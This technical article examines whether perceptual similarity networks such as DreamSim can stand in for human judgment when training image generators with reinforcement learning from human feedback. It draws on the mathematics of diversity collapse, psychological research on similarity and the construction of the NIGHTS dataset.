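# Using learned perceptual similarity models as stand-ins for human judgment in reinforcement learning from human feedback

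## Background: human feedback, image generators and the loss of variety

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good output but most people recognise one when they see it, as with a helpful answer or an attractive picture. Perceptual similarity networks also learn from human judgments. Such a network computes a distance between two images, and its distances predict which of two candidates a person will call more like a third image. DreamSim, from 2023, is a widely used example. Researchers who train image generators now use these networks in the feedback loop in place of people's judgments, mostly because the usual training makes a generator's pictures more alike. How well the substitution works depends on which judgments people normally supply to the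 loop and why the pictures lose variety.

### The feedback loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a model that can do the task at all. They then collect human comparisons of outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. Finally, they score the first model's outputs with the reward model and adjust the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert describes these steps for chatbots, but they also apply to image generators.

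People contribute preference judgments, which are answers to the question "which of these two is better?" In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gathered such judgments for images through a web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two generated images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The version of the dataset the researchers trained on has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the choices of the dataset's 631 most active users to model individual tastes.

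Kirstain and colleagues used these choices to build a reward model, PickScore, which appears in most of the experiments below. PickScore works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers, typically hundreds of them, that a network computes from an image or a text. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and two arrows that point the same way represent things the network treats as alike. The usual measure of this likeness is cosine similarity, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. For example, the two-entry lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a cosine distance of 0.4.

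PickScore starts from CLIP, a pair of networks that embed text and images in the same space, so that a picture lands near its caption. The score of an image is the inner product of its embedding with the prompt's embedding, times a learned constant. To turn two scores into a prediction, the model takes

P(first image preferred) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the networks until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as they can, with a tie counting as half and half. It took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

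On comparisons held back from training, PickScore scored 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing (the metric gives partial credit for ties). The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and had to guess what a stranger had in mind when typing the prompt, which helps explain their lower score. Still, 70% is not high for a model that will guide a whole training run. Reward models for text do about as well. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put their usual best accuracy at 60 to 75%. They also warn that the reward model, the generator and the final evaluation are not mathematically linked. A rising score is evidence of better outputs only while the score and output quality rise together. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where it still tracks the quality it stands for.

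Nearly all RLHF has therefore long trained against a stand-in, meaning a model whose outputs developers use where they would otherwise collect a human judgment. No person looks at the images during the third step. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the stored comparisons, but people don't judge the new outputs there either. For a network like DreamSim, the open question is which human judgment it replaces, because judging which of two images is more like a third is different from judging which is better.

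### How an image generator learns from scores

A text-to-image generator turns a prompt into a picture, starting from random noise. Many current ones, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, use a technique called flow matching, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe in a few lines. Take a real picture x₀ and a field of pure noise x₁, and blend them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁.

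The network takes the blend as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from picture to noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts at pure noise and follows that direction backwards in small steps. The steps are not random, so for a fixed prompt the picture depends only on the starting noise. A number called the seed determines that noise, so a generator's variety on a prompt is the range of pictures that different seeds produce.

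Reinforcement learning needs trial and error, which a process without chance can't supply. Flow-GRPO gets round this by adding fresh noise at every step, with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of images as it was. It can then apply group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that came from the training of language models. "Policy" is just the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic version of the loop. For one prompt the generator makes a group of images, 24 of them in Flow-GRPO. The reward model scores each one. The algorithm then computes each image's advantage:

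advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go. Suppose four images score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. Subtracting the mean, 0.73, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.022, gives advantages of roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The advantages would be exactly the same if the scores were ten times closer together, so small differences in reward can affect training as much as large ones.

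### Why the variety goes

Training of this kind often raises a generator's reward but narrows the range of images it produces. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls this narrowing diversity collapse. Most of it follows from the training objective rather than from a poor reward model or a clumsy algorithm.

Developers rarely maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for straying from the original generator:

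maximise (average reward under p) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref).

Here p is the distribution of images the generator produces for a prompt, p_ref is the distribution before training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under p of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

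r(x) − β·(log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) + 1) + λ = 0,

and rearranging gives the best possible generator under this objective:

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Each image's original probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward, which causes the loss of variety. If the original generator made daylight and lamplight portraits equally often, and the reward model scores daylight portraits 0.02 higher, the new ratio of daylight to lamplight portraits is exp(0.02/β).

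| β | How many times as common the better kind becomes | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.002 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |

A gap of 0.02 may well be noise in a reward model that correctly predicts seven choices in ten. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a more extreme example from language models, where a gap of 0.1 at the commonly used β of 0.001 yields a probability ratio above 10⁴³. They argue that a generator's loss of variety may be the correct solution to the problem its developers set.

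They also conclude from the same formula that if two kinds earn equal reward, their ratio stays the same as in the original generator, whatever the value of β. Even a perfectly fair reward model would therefore preserve the original generator's imbalances. For a kind that was nine times rarer to become equally common, its reward would have to be higher by β times the logarithm of nine, which is 0.022 at β = 0.01.

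Flow-GRPO uses β = 0.01 with PickScore. The penalty is much weaker than the table's mild result suggests, because the table assumes raw rewards and GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. In a group with a spread of 0.02, a gap of 0.02 counts as a gap of 1. On the other hand, real runs stop before they reach the optimum, which limits how far the model moves. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

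The penalty can keep every image possible and still leave some too rare for users to see. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for any positive β, the optimum gives every option some probability if the starting model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The mathematics is right, since an exponential never reaches zero, but a person who asks for four pictures, or even forty, will almost certainly never see an image with a probability of one in 22,000. Users notice the loss of variety long before the model collapses onto a single best image. That total collapse occurs only in the limit where β goes to zero, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, and only if one image scores strictly highest.

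The same paper points to another problem, this one in the training process. The penalty acts only through images that the generator still produces. Once a kind of image makes up only one in a hundred, about 79% of groups of 24 will contain no example of it for the update to reinforce.

Does the penalty cause the collapse, then, or resist it? *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the maximising of average reward and treats the penalty as a brake. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, show the pressure at work with an equation from evolutionary biology. If w is the share of one kind of image, training without a penalty changes it at the rate

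dw/dt = w · (that kind's average reward − the average reward overall).

When a kind of image with slightly above-average reward becomes more common, it raises the average, and more of the other kinds fall below it. Under this equation, the ratio between two kinds that start out equal is exp(gap × time), so training time has the same role as 1/β in the earlier formula. A penalty is therefore equivalent to stopping early under this equation, but not quite in practice. With the penalty, Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments kept image quality and reached nearly the same reward as without it, but training took longer. The equation leaves out the fact that a real generator shares its parameters across all kinds of image.

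In those experiments, quality scores rose even as the images lost variety. Training on PickScore without a penalty raised the average score on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.41. Separate measures of quality also rose, with a predictor of aesthetic ratings going from 5.39 to 6.15 and a second preference model, ImageReward, from 0.87 to 1.24. But the images converged on one style, and different seeds gave "nearly identical results". With the penalty, the average PickScore reached 23.31. Liu and colleagues report that the variety survived in this case and illustrate this with sample images.

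*Beyond the Dirac Delta* measures the loss of variety, and its results for the penalty are less encouraging. For each of 40 prompts, its team generated 40 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and averaged the squared distance between DreamSim embeddings over all pairs. (For embeddings of length one, this is twice the cosine distance.) The average was 0.647 for the original generator, 0.376 after GRPO training on PickScore, and 0.401 when the penalty was added, which recovered less than a tenth of the loss. The team was promoting a rival method, so it had some reason to make the standard one look bad. Differences in β or in the length of training could also explain much of the gap between the two reports.

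Changing β cannot solve the remaining problem, which is the form of the reward. PickScore takes one prompt and one image and returns one number, so 24 copies of a picture that scores 0.9 have the same average reward as 24 quite different pictures that each score 0.9. Only the penalty term in the objective can differ between the two sets, and it measures distance from the old generator, not similarity between images. GRPO compares images within a group only by their scores. If all 24 are identical, every advantage is zero and the update has no direction in which to restore variety.

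A more accurate reward model of the same form would still not measure how alike two images are. Pick-a-Pic's users compared pairs of images hundreds of thousands of times. They were asked each time which image was better, but never whether the two were alike.

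## Similarity, preference and diversity are three different judgments

Researchers usually collect similarity judgments by showing people a triplet, made up of a reference image and two candidates, and asking which candidate is more like the reference. They do this because it is hard to say whether two pictures are alike without a scale. Preference judgments, like those in Pick-a-Pic, need no reference image. A diversity judgment concerns a whole set of images. It can be about how varied they look together (perceived diversity) or whether they vary in the ways a person wants (valued diversity).

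### Four pictures and two people

Take the prompt "a cottage by a lake" and four results: a watercolour at dawn, a watercolour at dusk, a photograph at dawn and a photograph at dusk. Ana and Ben both think that the medium matters more to likeness than the light does. Any of the four pictures can be the reference, with three ways to choose two candidates from the rest, which makes twelve triplets. Ana and Ben give the same answer to all twelve, and these distances fit their answers:

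| Pair | Distance | Who wants this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same medium, different light | 0.2 | Ana |
| Different medium, same light | 0.5 | Ben |
| Different medium, different light | 0.6 | Neither |

Ana likes the watercolour at dusk best, and Ben likes the photograph at dawn. Their twelve answers don't predict this. Ana has settled on watercolour for a book cover, so she wants to keep two watercolours in different light. Ben hasn't settled on a medium, so he wants to keep a watercolour and a photograph in the same light to compare them fairly. A program that kept the two most distant pictures would give both of them a pair they didn't want.

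Preferences don't determine similarity or diversity judgments either. Someone who ranks the four pictures exactly as Ana does might still think that light matters more than medium to how similar two pictures are. Someone whose two favourites are both dusk pictures might want to show a client one picture in each light, so the best set may leave out a favourite.

The twelve answers don't even determine how varied a set looks. Each triplet compares two distances from the same reference, so none compares the distance between the two watercolours with the distance between the two photographs. If Ben's distance between the photographs were 0.4 instead of 0.2, all his answers would stay the same, but he would find the photographs more varied than the watercolours, while Ana would find the two pairs equally varied.

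Similarity and preference usually agree in the common case where people compare altered copies of an undamaged image, because the copy closer to the original usually looks better. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgments of small image patches, most of them about which of two altered copies is closer to the original. They treated this task as separate from rating image quality, though the two would usually favor the same copy. In a group of 24 images from a generator, none is the original, so being closer to another image does not make an image better.

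### Similar in what respect?

Ana and Ben agreed because they gave the same weight to medium and light. The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that a claim of likeness means little until someone has chosen how much each property counts. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), Goodman rejects the obvious definitions. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they have to share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else.

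Counting shared properties can't rank the pairs by similarity if, like Goodman, we treat a property as the class of things that have it. In a world of n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so every pair of the four cottage pictures shares four. The two watercolours, for example, share the class containing just the two of them, the two classes that add one photograph, and the class of all four.

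This argument lets any arbitrary grouping count as a property. Goodman argues that even if we count only the properties that matter, which ones matter depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, an onlooker may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about their destination. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red. The colourless ones look more alike, but one holds water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person should group the red glass with the colourless water.

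Saying how two things are similar makes the claim clear but makes the word "similar" redundant. Saying that two pictures are similar in being watercolours just means that both are watercolours. Goodman describes "is similar to" as "little more than a blank to be filled".

Another of his arguments concerns sets. Suppose one disc is red and blue, a second is blue and yellow, and a third is yellow and red. Each pair shares one colour, but no colour is on all three discs. In a second set, the discs are red and blue, red and yellow, and red and green. Each pair still shares exactly one colour, but red is on every disc. If likeness depends only on the number of shared colours, the pairwise likenesses are the same in both sets, yet only the second set would bother someone tired of red. A diversity judgment can therefore depend on a property of the whole set that pairwise comparisons miss.

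### Tversky's experiments and the cosine distance

The psychologist Amos Tversky brought experiments to the question. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, criticised models that represent things as points in a space and treat dissimilarity as the distance between them. Perceptual similarity networks do the same with embeddings. His alternative, the contrast model, describes each thing by a set of features:

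S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A).

Here A and B are the sets of features of a and b. A ∩ B holds the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Tversky argued that when people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β.

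For example, a sketch might show a cottage and a lake, while a painting shows both plus a boat, mountains and mist. If each feature counts as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the sketch to the painting is 2 − 0.8·0 − 0.2·3 = 1.4, and the similarity of the painting to the sketch is 2 − 0.8·3 − 0.2·0 = −0.4. With these weights, the image with fewer features is more similar to the one with more features than the reverse.

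Tversky found this asymmetry in several experiments. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two groups of 77 rated 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and the ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. The effect also appeared when 32 people saw two block letters flash one after the other, for about a millisecond each, and said whether they were identical. One letter was a standard they knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard.

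A cosine distance can't reproduce any of this, because it is the same in either order. The loss matters less here than one might expect. Two pictures in a generated set have no natural order, and Tversky himself expected symmetry when people judge how similar two things are to each other. Triplets don't reveal the asymmetry either. If the prominence of features simply adds up, his formula splits into

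S(a, b) = σ(a, b) + k·(f(B) − f(A)), with k = (α − β)/2,

where σ is the same in both directions. For the sketch and the painting, σ is 0.5 and the second term is plus or minus 0.9. In a triplet, b is the reference for both candidates, so f(B) adds the same amount to each and can't affect the choice. Subtracting 2k·f(B) therefore changes no answer, and it leaves σ(a, b) − k·f(A) − k·f(B), which is symmetric. Some symmetric measure will thus give every triplet answer that the asymmetric formula gives, though it need not be a cosine distance.

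Tversky also doubted the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from a to c is at most the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. This objection applies only in part to cosine distance, which can break the rule. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the first and second are 0.29 apart, as are the second and third, but the first and third are 1 apart. The angles between vectors do obey the rule, though, and this limits the cosine distances. If Jamaica and Cuba were 0.1 apart, and Cuba and Russia were too, Jamaica and Russia could be at most 0.38 apart.

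A more serious problem for anyone measuring diversity is that people can judge one pair to be both more similar and more different than another. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. West and East Germany were chosen over Ceylon and Nepal by 67% of the first group and 70% of the second. Tversky argued that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive features when they judge difference. A pair that people know well has many features of both kinds, so it can be chosen on both questions.

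A single distance can't rank one pair as both more similar and more different than another, since the closer pair is always the less different one. A network trained on answers to "which is more alike?" may therefore misjudge which pictures people would say differ most, and errors seem most likely with richly detailed pictures. It is less clear how often people's judgments of similarity and difference diverge in this way. Tversky's own ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries had a correlation of −0.98, so they were almost exact opposites. But in *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) report correlations of only −0.67 and −0.70 from an earlier study of theirs.

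### Context, and the other picture in the comparison

A fixed distance between two images also doesn't depend on what else is in view. Tversky showed people a neutral face and asked which of three others was most like it. When the choices were one frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% chose the frowning face and 42% chose the first smiling face. When a second frowning face replaced the second smiling one, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% chose the remaining smiling face. He concluded that the replacement changed how people grouped the faces, and that the grouping changed which faces looked similar.

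Vote splitting could also explain the result without any change in how similar people think the faces are. If half the population always thinks a neutral face is more like a smile, a second smiling face will take some of their votes from the first. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the face test and a version with countries on larger samples, and also had people rank all the options, which removes the splitting. In the original format, the effect was smaller than Tversky's, at 0.23 standard deviations. In the rankings it fell to 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.25, though one of the four samples, American online workers judging faces, still showed a clear shift. Tversky's experiment is therefore weak evidence against a fixed distance, especially for triplets, which have only two candidates.

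More recently, *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) reported that models predict human similarity judgments more accurately when they take context into account. The data came from people who saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers combined the two picked images with an unpicked one and had models predict which of the three was the odd one out. In one case, the query was a deer, and people picked a dog and a horse-drawn cart but not a canoe. A model with a fixed similarity measure and no access to the query chose the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. Letting the query image change the weights of the embedding's dimensions raised accuracy by up to 15%.

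Some of that gain comes from the design, because people had answered a question about the deer, while the fixed model was not given the deer image. A fixed distance could also have used the deer, by measuring how far each of the three images was from it. But the cart belongs with the dog for one purpose and with the canoe for another, and one number for each pair can't express both groupings.

Medin and colleagues went further than Tversky and argued that comparing two things helps to select the respect in which they are judged similar. They gave 24 students pairs of drawings and asked them to list the similarities and differences. One drawing in each set was ambiguous, such as a shape with three or four prongs, depending on whether the last bump counts. Students tended to say this shape had three prongs when it was paired with a clearly three-pronged shape, and four when it was paired with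 a four-pronged one. Descriptions that fitted the paired drawing outnumbered the others by about three to one.

In another of their experiments, students rated the similarity of word pairs from 1 to 9. When the pairs were shown separately, sunrise/sunset scored 4.6 and sunrise/sunbeam scored 5.2. When all three words appeared together, the order reversed, with scores of 6.4 and 5.7. Full reversals were rare, but opposites generally seemed more alike once a third word drew attention to what they shared. *On the similarity of features* raises a related objection to Tversky's model, that people identify features by judging similarity, so the features can't be listed beforehand.

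A network like DreamSim embeds each image without any information about the image it will be compared with. It can place the ambiguous shape between the three-pronged and four-pronged ones, which may be enough to predict many choices. But unlike the students, it can't change its description of the shape to suit the comparison.

Medin and colleagues did not conclude from their results that Goodman was right. In their view, similarity varies in regular ways that psychologists can study, and people usually understand one another without naming the respect in which two things are similar. They also thought he had missed how people combine many properties into one judgment. For example, someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal is like a zebra can guess that it has hooves.

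### The reply from quick judgments

The designers of perceptual networks know this objection. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and call such judgments "cognitively penetrable", meaning that people can consciously choose which respect to use. The usual reply is that quick, unreflective judgments leave less room for choosing. Zhang and colleagues used patches only 64 pixels wide, partly so that the picture's meaning would not affect the judgment, and people took about three seconds per judgment. As a check, they also briefly showed people pairs of patches and asked whether they were the same, a question with a correct answer. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, used whole images and kept only triplets on which the judges were unanimous.

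If people agree without thinking about it, they are presumably already judging similarity in the same respect, and nobody needs to name it. Medin and colleagues consider a strong version of this idea, in which perception rigidly fixes similarity. Goodman would then be technically right, but "similar" would be a harmless abbreviation for "similar as the perceptual system has it". This reply justifies training a network on such answers, because the answers are repeatable and a network that predicts them has learned something real about how people see.

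But even on this reply, people still judge the pictures similar in a particular respect, which the experimenters set when they choose the pictures, the viewing time and the triplets to keep. Goodman made a similar point about laboratory scales for colours and sounds, which he thought create a measure of likeness more than they reflect one. The reply also covers only the cases on which people agree. For a pair like the red square and the blue circle, the network still returns two distances, and one will usually be smaller, but the difference doesn't reflect a shared human judgment.

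How quickly people judge similarity also affects which respects count. Medin and colleagues cite evidence that people notice attributes, such as colour, earlier than relations, such as who is giving something to whom. A picture of a woman feeding a squirrel and one of a woman accepting food may look much the same at a glance, although the difference could matter a great deal to an illustrator. Medin and colleagues accept that a purely perceptual similarity would be well defined but think it would explain far less than psychologists want it to.

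In *Deep Perceptual Similarity is Adaptable to Ambiguous Contexts*, Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki (2023) argue that no single metric can suit every context. They retrain networks to rank distortions by how much they disrupt similarity in a given context. The retrained networks lost little accuracy on a general test of perceptual similarity. This approach meets Goodman's demand, since someone has to specify the context before training. Ana would need a metric that responds to light and Ben one that responds to medium, even though they agreed on all twelve triplets.

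## DreamSim: how human choices became a distance

Before DreamSim, researchers who wanted a learned measure of likeness mostly used LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang and colleagues built it from their judgments of small patches. LPIPS passes two patches through a network that has already learned to classify photographs, and compares the network's internal activity at several layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every position in the patch. LPIPS scales these lists to length one and computes

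d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers of (the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (y − y₀)‖²),

where y and y₀ are the two patches' lists at the same position, w holds one weight for each entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The human judgments set only the weights, 1,472 of them in one version.

The tuned weights mattered less than the network. Without them, three classification networks matched people's choices 67 to 69% of the time. Older formulas that compare pixels or local contrast managed about 63%, and people matched one another 73.9% of the time. Untrained networks did little better than the formulas. Zhang and colleagues concluded that networks learn a measure of visual likeness largely as a by-product of learning to recognise things. They also retrained a whole network on the judgments. It improved on the kinds of distortion in the training data, but did worse on the output of real image-processing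 software than a network with only the weights tuned.

A small patch can't show how a dog is standing or how many cups are on a table. Fu and colleagues wanted a distance that reflects such differences, so they collected judgments of whole images.

### Twenty thousand undisputed triplets

DreamSim used 100,000 triplets generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early version of the generator family described above. Each prompt had the form "An image of a" followed by a category, such as a flower, a food or a type of scene, from the labels of six well-known image collections. The three images in a triplet came from the same prompt, so they differ as pictures from different seeds do, in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or the number of objects. This supports using DreamSim on generated images, because a group of outputs for one prompt is much the same kind of material as these triplets, whereas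 LPIPS was built on blurred and recoloured patches.

Crowd workers judged 62 triplets per assignment, at roughly three seconds each. Ten were traps in which one candidate was the reference itself. About a fifth of the workers failed at least one trap, and the researchers threw out all of those workers' answers.

The voting ran for ten rounds, and a triplet dropped out as soon as two people disagreed about it. The 20,019 triplets that remained had about seven unanimous votes each, rather than ten, because votes from workers who failed a trap didn't count. The researchers named the dataset NIGHTS, for Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity, and set aside a tenth of it for testing. They paid the workers less than $5,000 in total.

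Fu and colleagues meant the filter to leave only "cognitively impenetrable" judgments, which a person's knowledge and goals can't alter. Optical illusions are the standard example, because two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. They wanted choices that were automatic, stable and shared by everyone, but unanimity is direct evidence only that the choices were shared, since seven people might also agree because they all deliberately counted the cups.

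As a check, the researchers ran a test of just-noticeable differences, like the earlier one on patches. People saw four images in a row for half a second each, then said whether the first and third were identical and whether the second and fourth were. They called 20.4% of the altered images identical to the original. The researchers kept the triplets in which people mistook exactly one of the two candidates for the reference. (The paper gives the number of these triplets as 411 in the text but 137 in a table.) Across a range of similarity measures, those that did well on this test also did well at predicting the original choices, which makes it less likely that those choices came from deliberate strategies. But the check covers only images so alike that people confuse them at a glance, and most of the triplets are not like that.

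Human faces appear in under 0.5% of the data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 tended to produce malformed people, so the researchers left out categories such as "man" and "baby". The faces that remain come from categories such as "lab coat" and "bonnet". Fu and colleagues say that pictures of people fall outside the range the network was built for, which is a problem for anyone who wants varied portraits. *AlignFace* (2026) describes a separate similarity measure for faces. Its data came from 78 people who gave 8,880 ratings of face triplets, each containing an original and two edited versions.

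### Three networks and one loss

DreamSim combines three existing networks: CLIP, an open-source counterpart called OpenCLIP, and DINO, which learned from images without captions or labels. It joins their embeddings of an image end to end into a list of 1,792 numbers. The DreamSim distance between two images is the cosine distance between their lists.

The training set of 15,941 triplets is tiny for networks of this size, so Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights and adds a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, here with an inner dimension of 16. Correcting a 768 by 768 matrix therefore requires training 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. In total, the researchers tuned about 0.67% of each network's parameters. This worked better than retraining all the weights or training a small extra network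 on top of the unchanged ones. Training took about three hours on a single graphics card.

The training objective is a hinge loss. Call the distances from the reference to the two candidates d₀ and d₁, and let y be 1 if people chose the second candidate and −1 if they chose the first. Then

loss = max(0, 0.05 − y·(d₀ − d₁)).

Suppose the distances from the reference are 0.30 and 0.28, and people chose the second candidate. The network ranks the candidates correctly, but the difference of 0.02 is less than the required margin of 0.05, so the loss is 0.03. Training moves the second candidate closer to the reference and the first further away. If the difference were 0.10, the loss would be zero and the triplet would have no further effect. If people had chosen the first candidate, the original distances would have given a loss of 0.07.

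This formula uses only the difference between the two distances, so distances of 0.80 and 0.78 would also give a loss of 0.03. Once the chosen candidate is closer by more than 0.05, the loss is the same whether that candidate is almost a copy of the reference or only somewhat closer than the other one. The raters never reported how much more similar it was, so the model couldn't learn this from them. The overall scale of DreamSim distances must therefore come largely from the three original networks, not from human answers. No triplet compared images from different categories, so the distance between a teapot and a horse depends even less on human judgment.

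### What 96% measures

The table gives the share of test triplets on which each measure picked the same candidate as the raters.

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% |
| SSIM, an older formula based on local statistics | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO joined, before tuning | 90.8% |
| CLIP alone, tuned | 93.9% |
| DINO alone, tuned | 94.6% |
| OpenCLIP alone, tuned | 95.5% |
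| DreamSim (all three, tuned) | 96.2% |

Most of the networks' agreement with human similarity judgments was present before they were trained on any, as Zhang and colleagues' results would suggest. Tuning then removed nearly three-fifths of the remaining errors. Combining the three networks adds less. DreamSim leads tuned OpenCLIP by 0.7 points, which may be partly luck, since scores ranged from 95.1% to 96.3% when Fu and colleagues repeated the training five times from different random starting points. They also released the single-network versions, which run about three times faster.

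All these rates cover only triplets on which everyone agreed. The researchers had dropped the other four in five, which were the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues kept their split votes, which is why people in their data agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time. Comparing DreamSim's 96.2% with that number therefore doesn't show that the network judges similarity better than people do.

The filtering records give a rough estimate of how much harder the full set was. The second vote removed 18,904 of the roughly 93,000 triplets that had a usable second answer, so two people disagreed on about one triplet in five. If the same share p of people chose the more popular candidate on every triplet, two people would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.8 when p is about 0.89. If the share varies between triplets, its average is lower. So on the original 100,000 triplets, even a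 model that always predicted the more popular choice would match a randomly chosen person at most about 89% of the time.

Unanimous agreement here means that about seven people agreed, so interpreting it needs some care. If one person in ten would choose differently, a triplet still has a 48% chance of getting seven matching votes. The last step of the filter cut the pool from 22,098 triplets to 20,019, a loss of 9%, even though all 22,098 had already passed many rounds of agreement. Some of the late disagreements were surely mistakes, but one more rater might well have matched the final labels less often than DreamSim does.

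Full agreement is unusual in other collections too. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark of similarity judgments on text and images, all the raters gave the same answer in only 28.8% of cases, and a majority outvoted a minority in another 46.9%. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), which applies models of economic choice to image comparisons, raises the possibility that each person judges likeness consistently but differently from others, in which case minority answers aren't just noise. This is unconfirmed because the data didn't record which answers came from the same person. If it's right, the NIGHTS filter removed real differences between people along with careless answers.

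One of Fu and colleagues' studies had no unanimity filter. They used five measures to find the images closest to a query in a large collection, then showed people one result from each and asked which was most similar. People picked DreamSim's result 36.8% of the time on a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions, and 33.6% on ordinary photographs. The runners-up scored 28.7% and 28.1%, and random choice would give 20%. DreamSim was the best of the five, but people preferred another measure's result about two times in three.

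### What the distance depends on

To find out which image properties affect DreamSim's predictions, the researchers altered one property at a time and counted how often the predicted answer stayed the same. Flipping the reference image changed the fewest answers, while removing colour, shading or fine structure changed more. Filling the foreground with random noise changed more answers than doing the same to the background. These tests measured only the network, and people may well weigh the same properties differently.

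The emphasis on foreground fits a second comparison, in which Fu and colleagues checked how often DreamSim made the same choices as very simple measures. On the NIGHTS images, DreamSim agreed with a measure that compares only foreground colours 71.7% of the time, and with one that compares only background colours 65.4% of the time. LPIPS agreed slightly more often with the background measure (62.0%) than with the foreground one (60.6%). *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) similarly notes that flaws in a prominent object raise the DreamSim distance more than flaws confined to the background. DreamSim would probably understate the variety in ten portraits of the same woman against ten different landscapes.

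DreamSim is also sensitive to layout. When the researchers used sketches to search for photographs, and photographs to search for sketches, it tended to preserve the position and size of the subject. For example, it returned a small boat in a corner where OpenCLIP and DINO missed that detail. Fu and colleagues also report that the network is sensitive to the presence of people, but the measured effect is small. On 10,000 triplets of ordinary photographs, DreamSim chose the candidate that matched the reference in the area occupied by people 55.3% of the time, compared with 55.2% for untuned OpenCLIP and 50% for chance. Any such sensitivity was probably present before tuning, since NIGHTS contains so few people.

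### Appearance and category

Tuning on NIGHTS reduced agreement with people on THINGS, a dataset of judgments in which people see pictures of three everyday objects, such as an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, and pick the odd one out. Their choices depend more on what the objects are than on how the pictures look. Agreement on Zhang and colleagues' patches generally rose after tuning.

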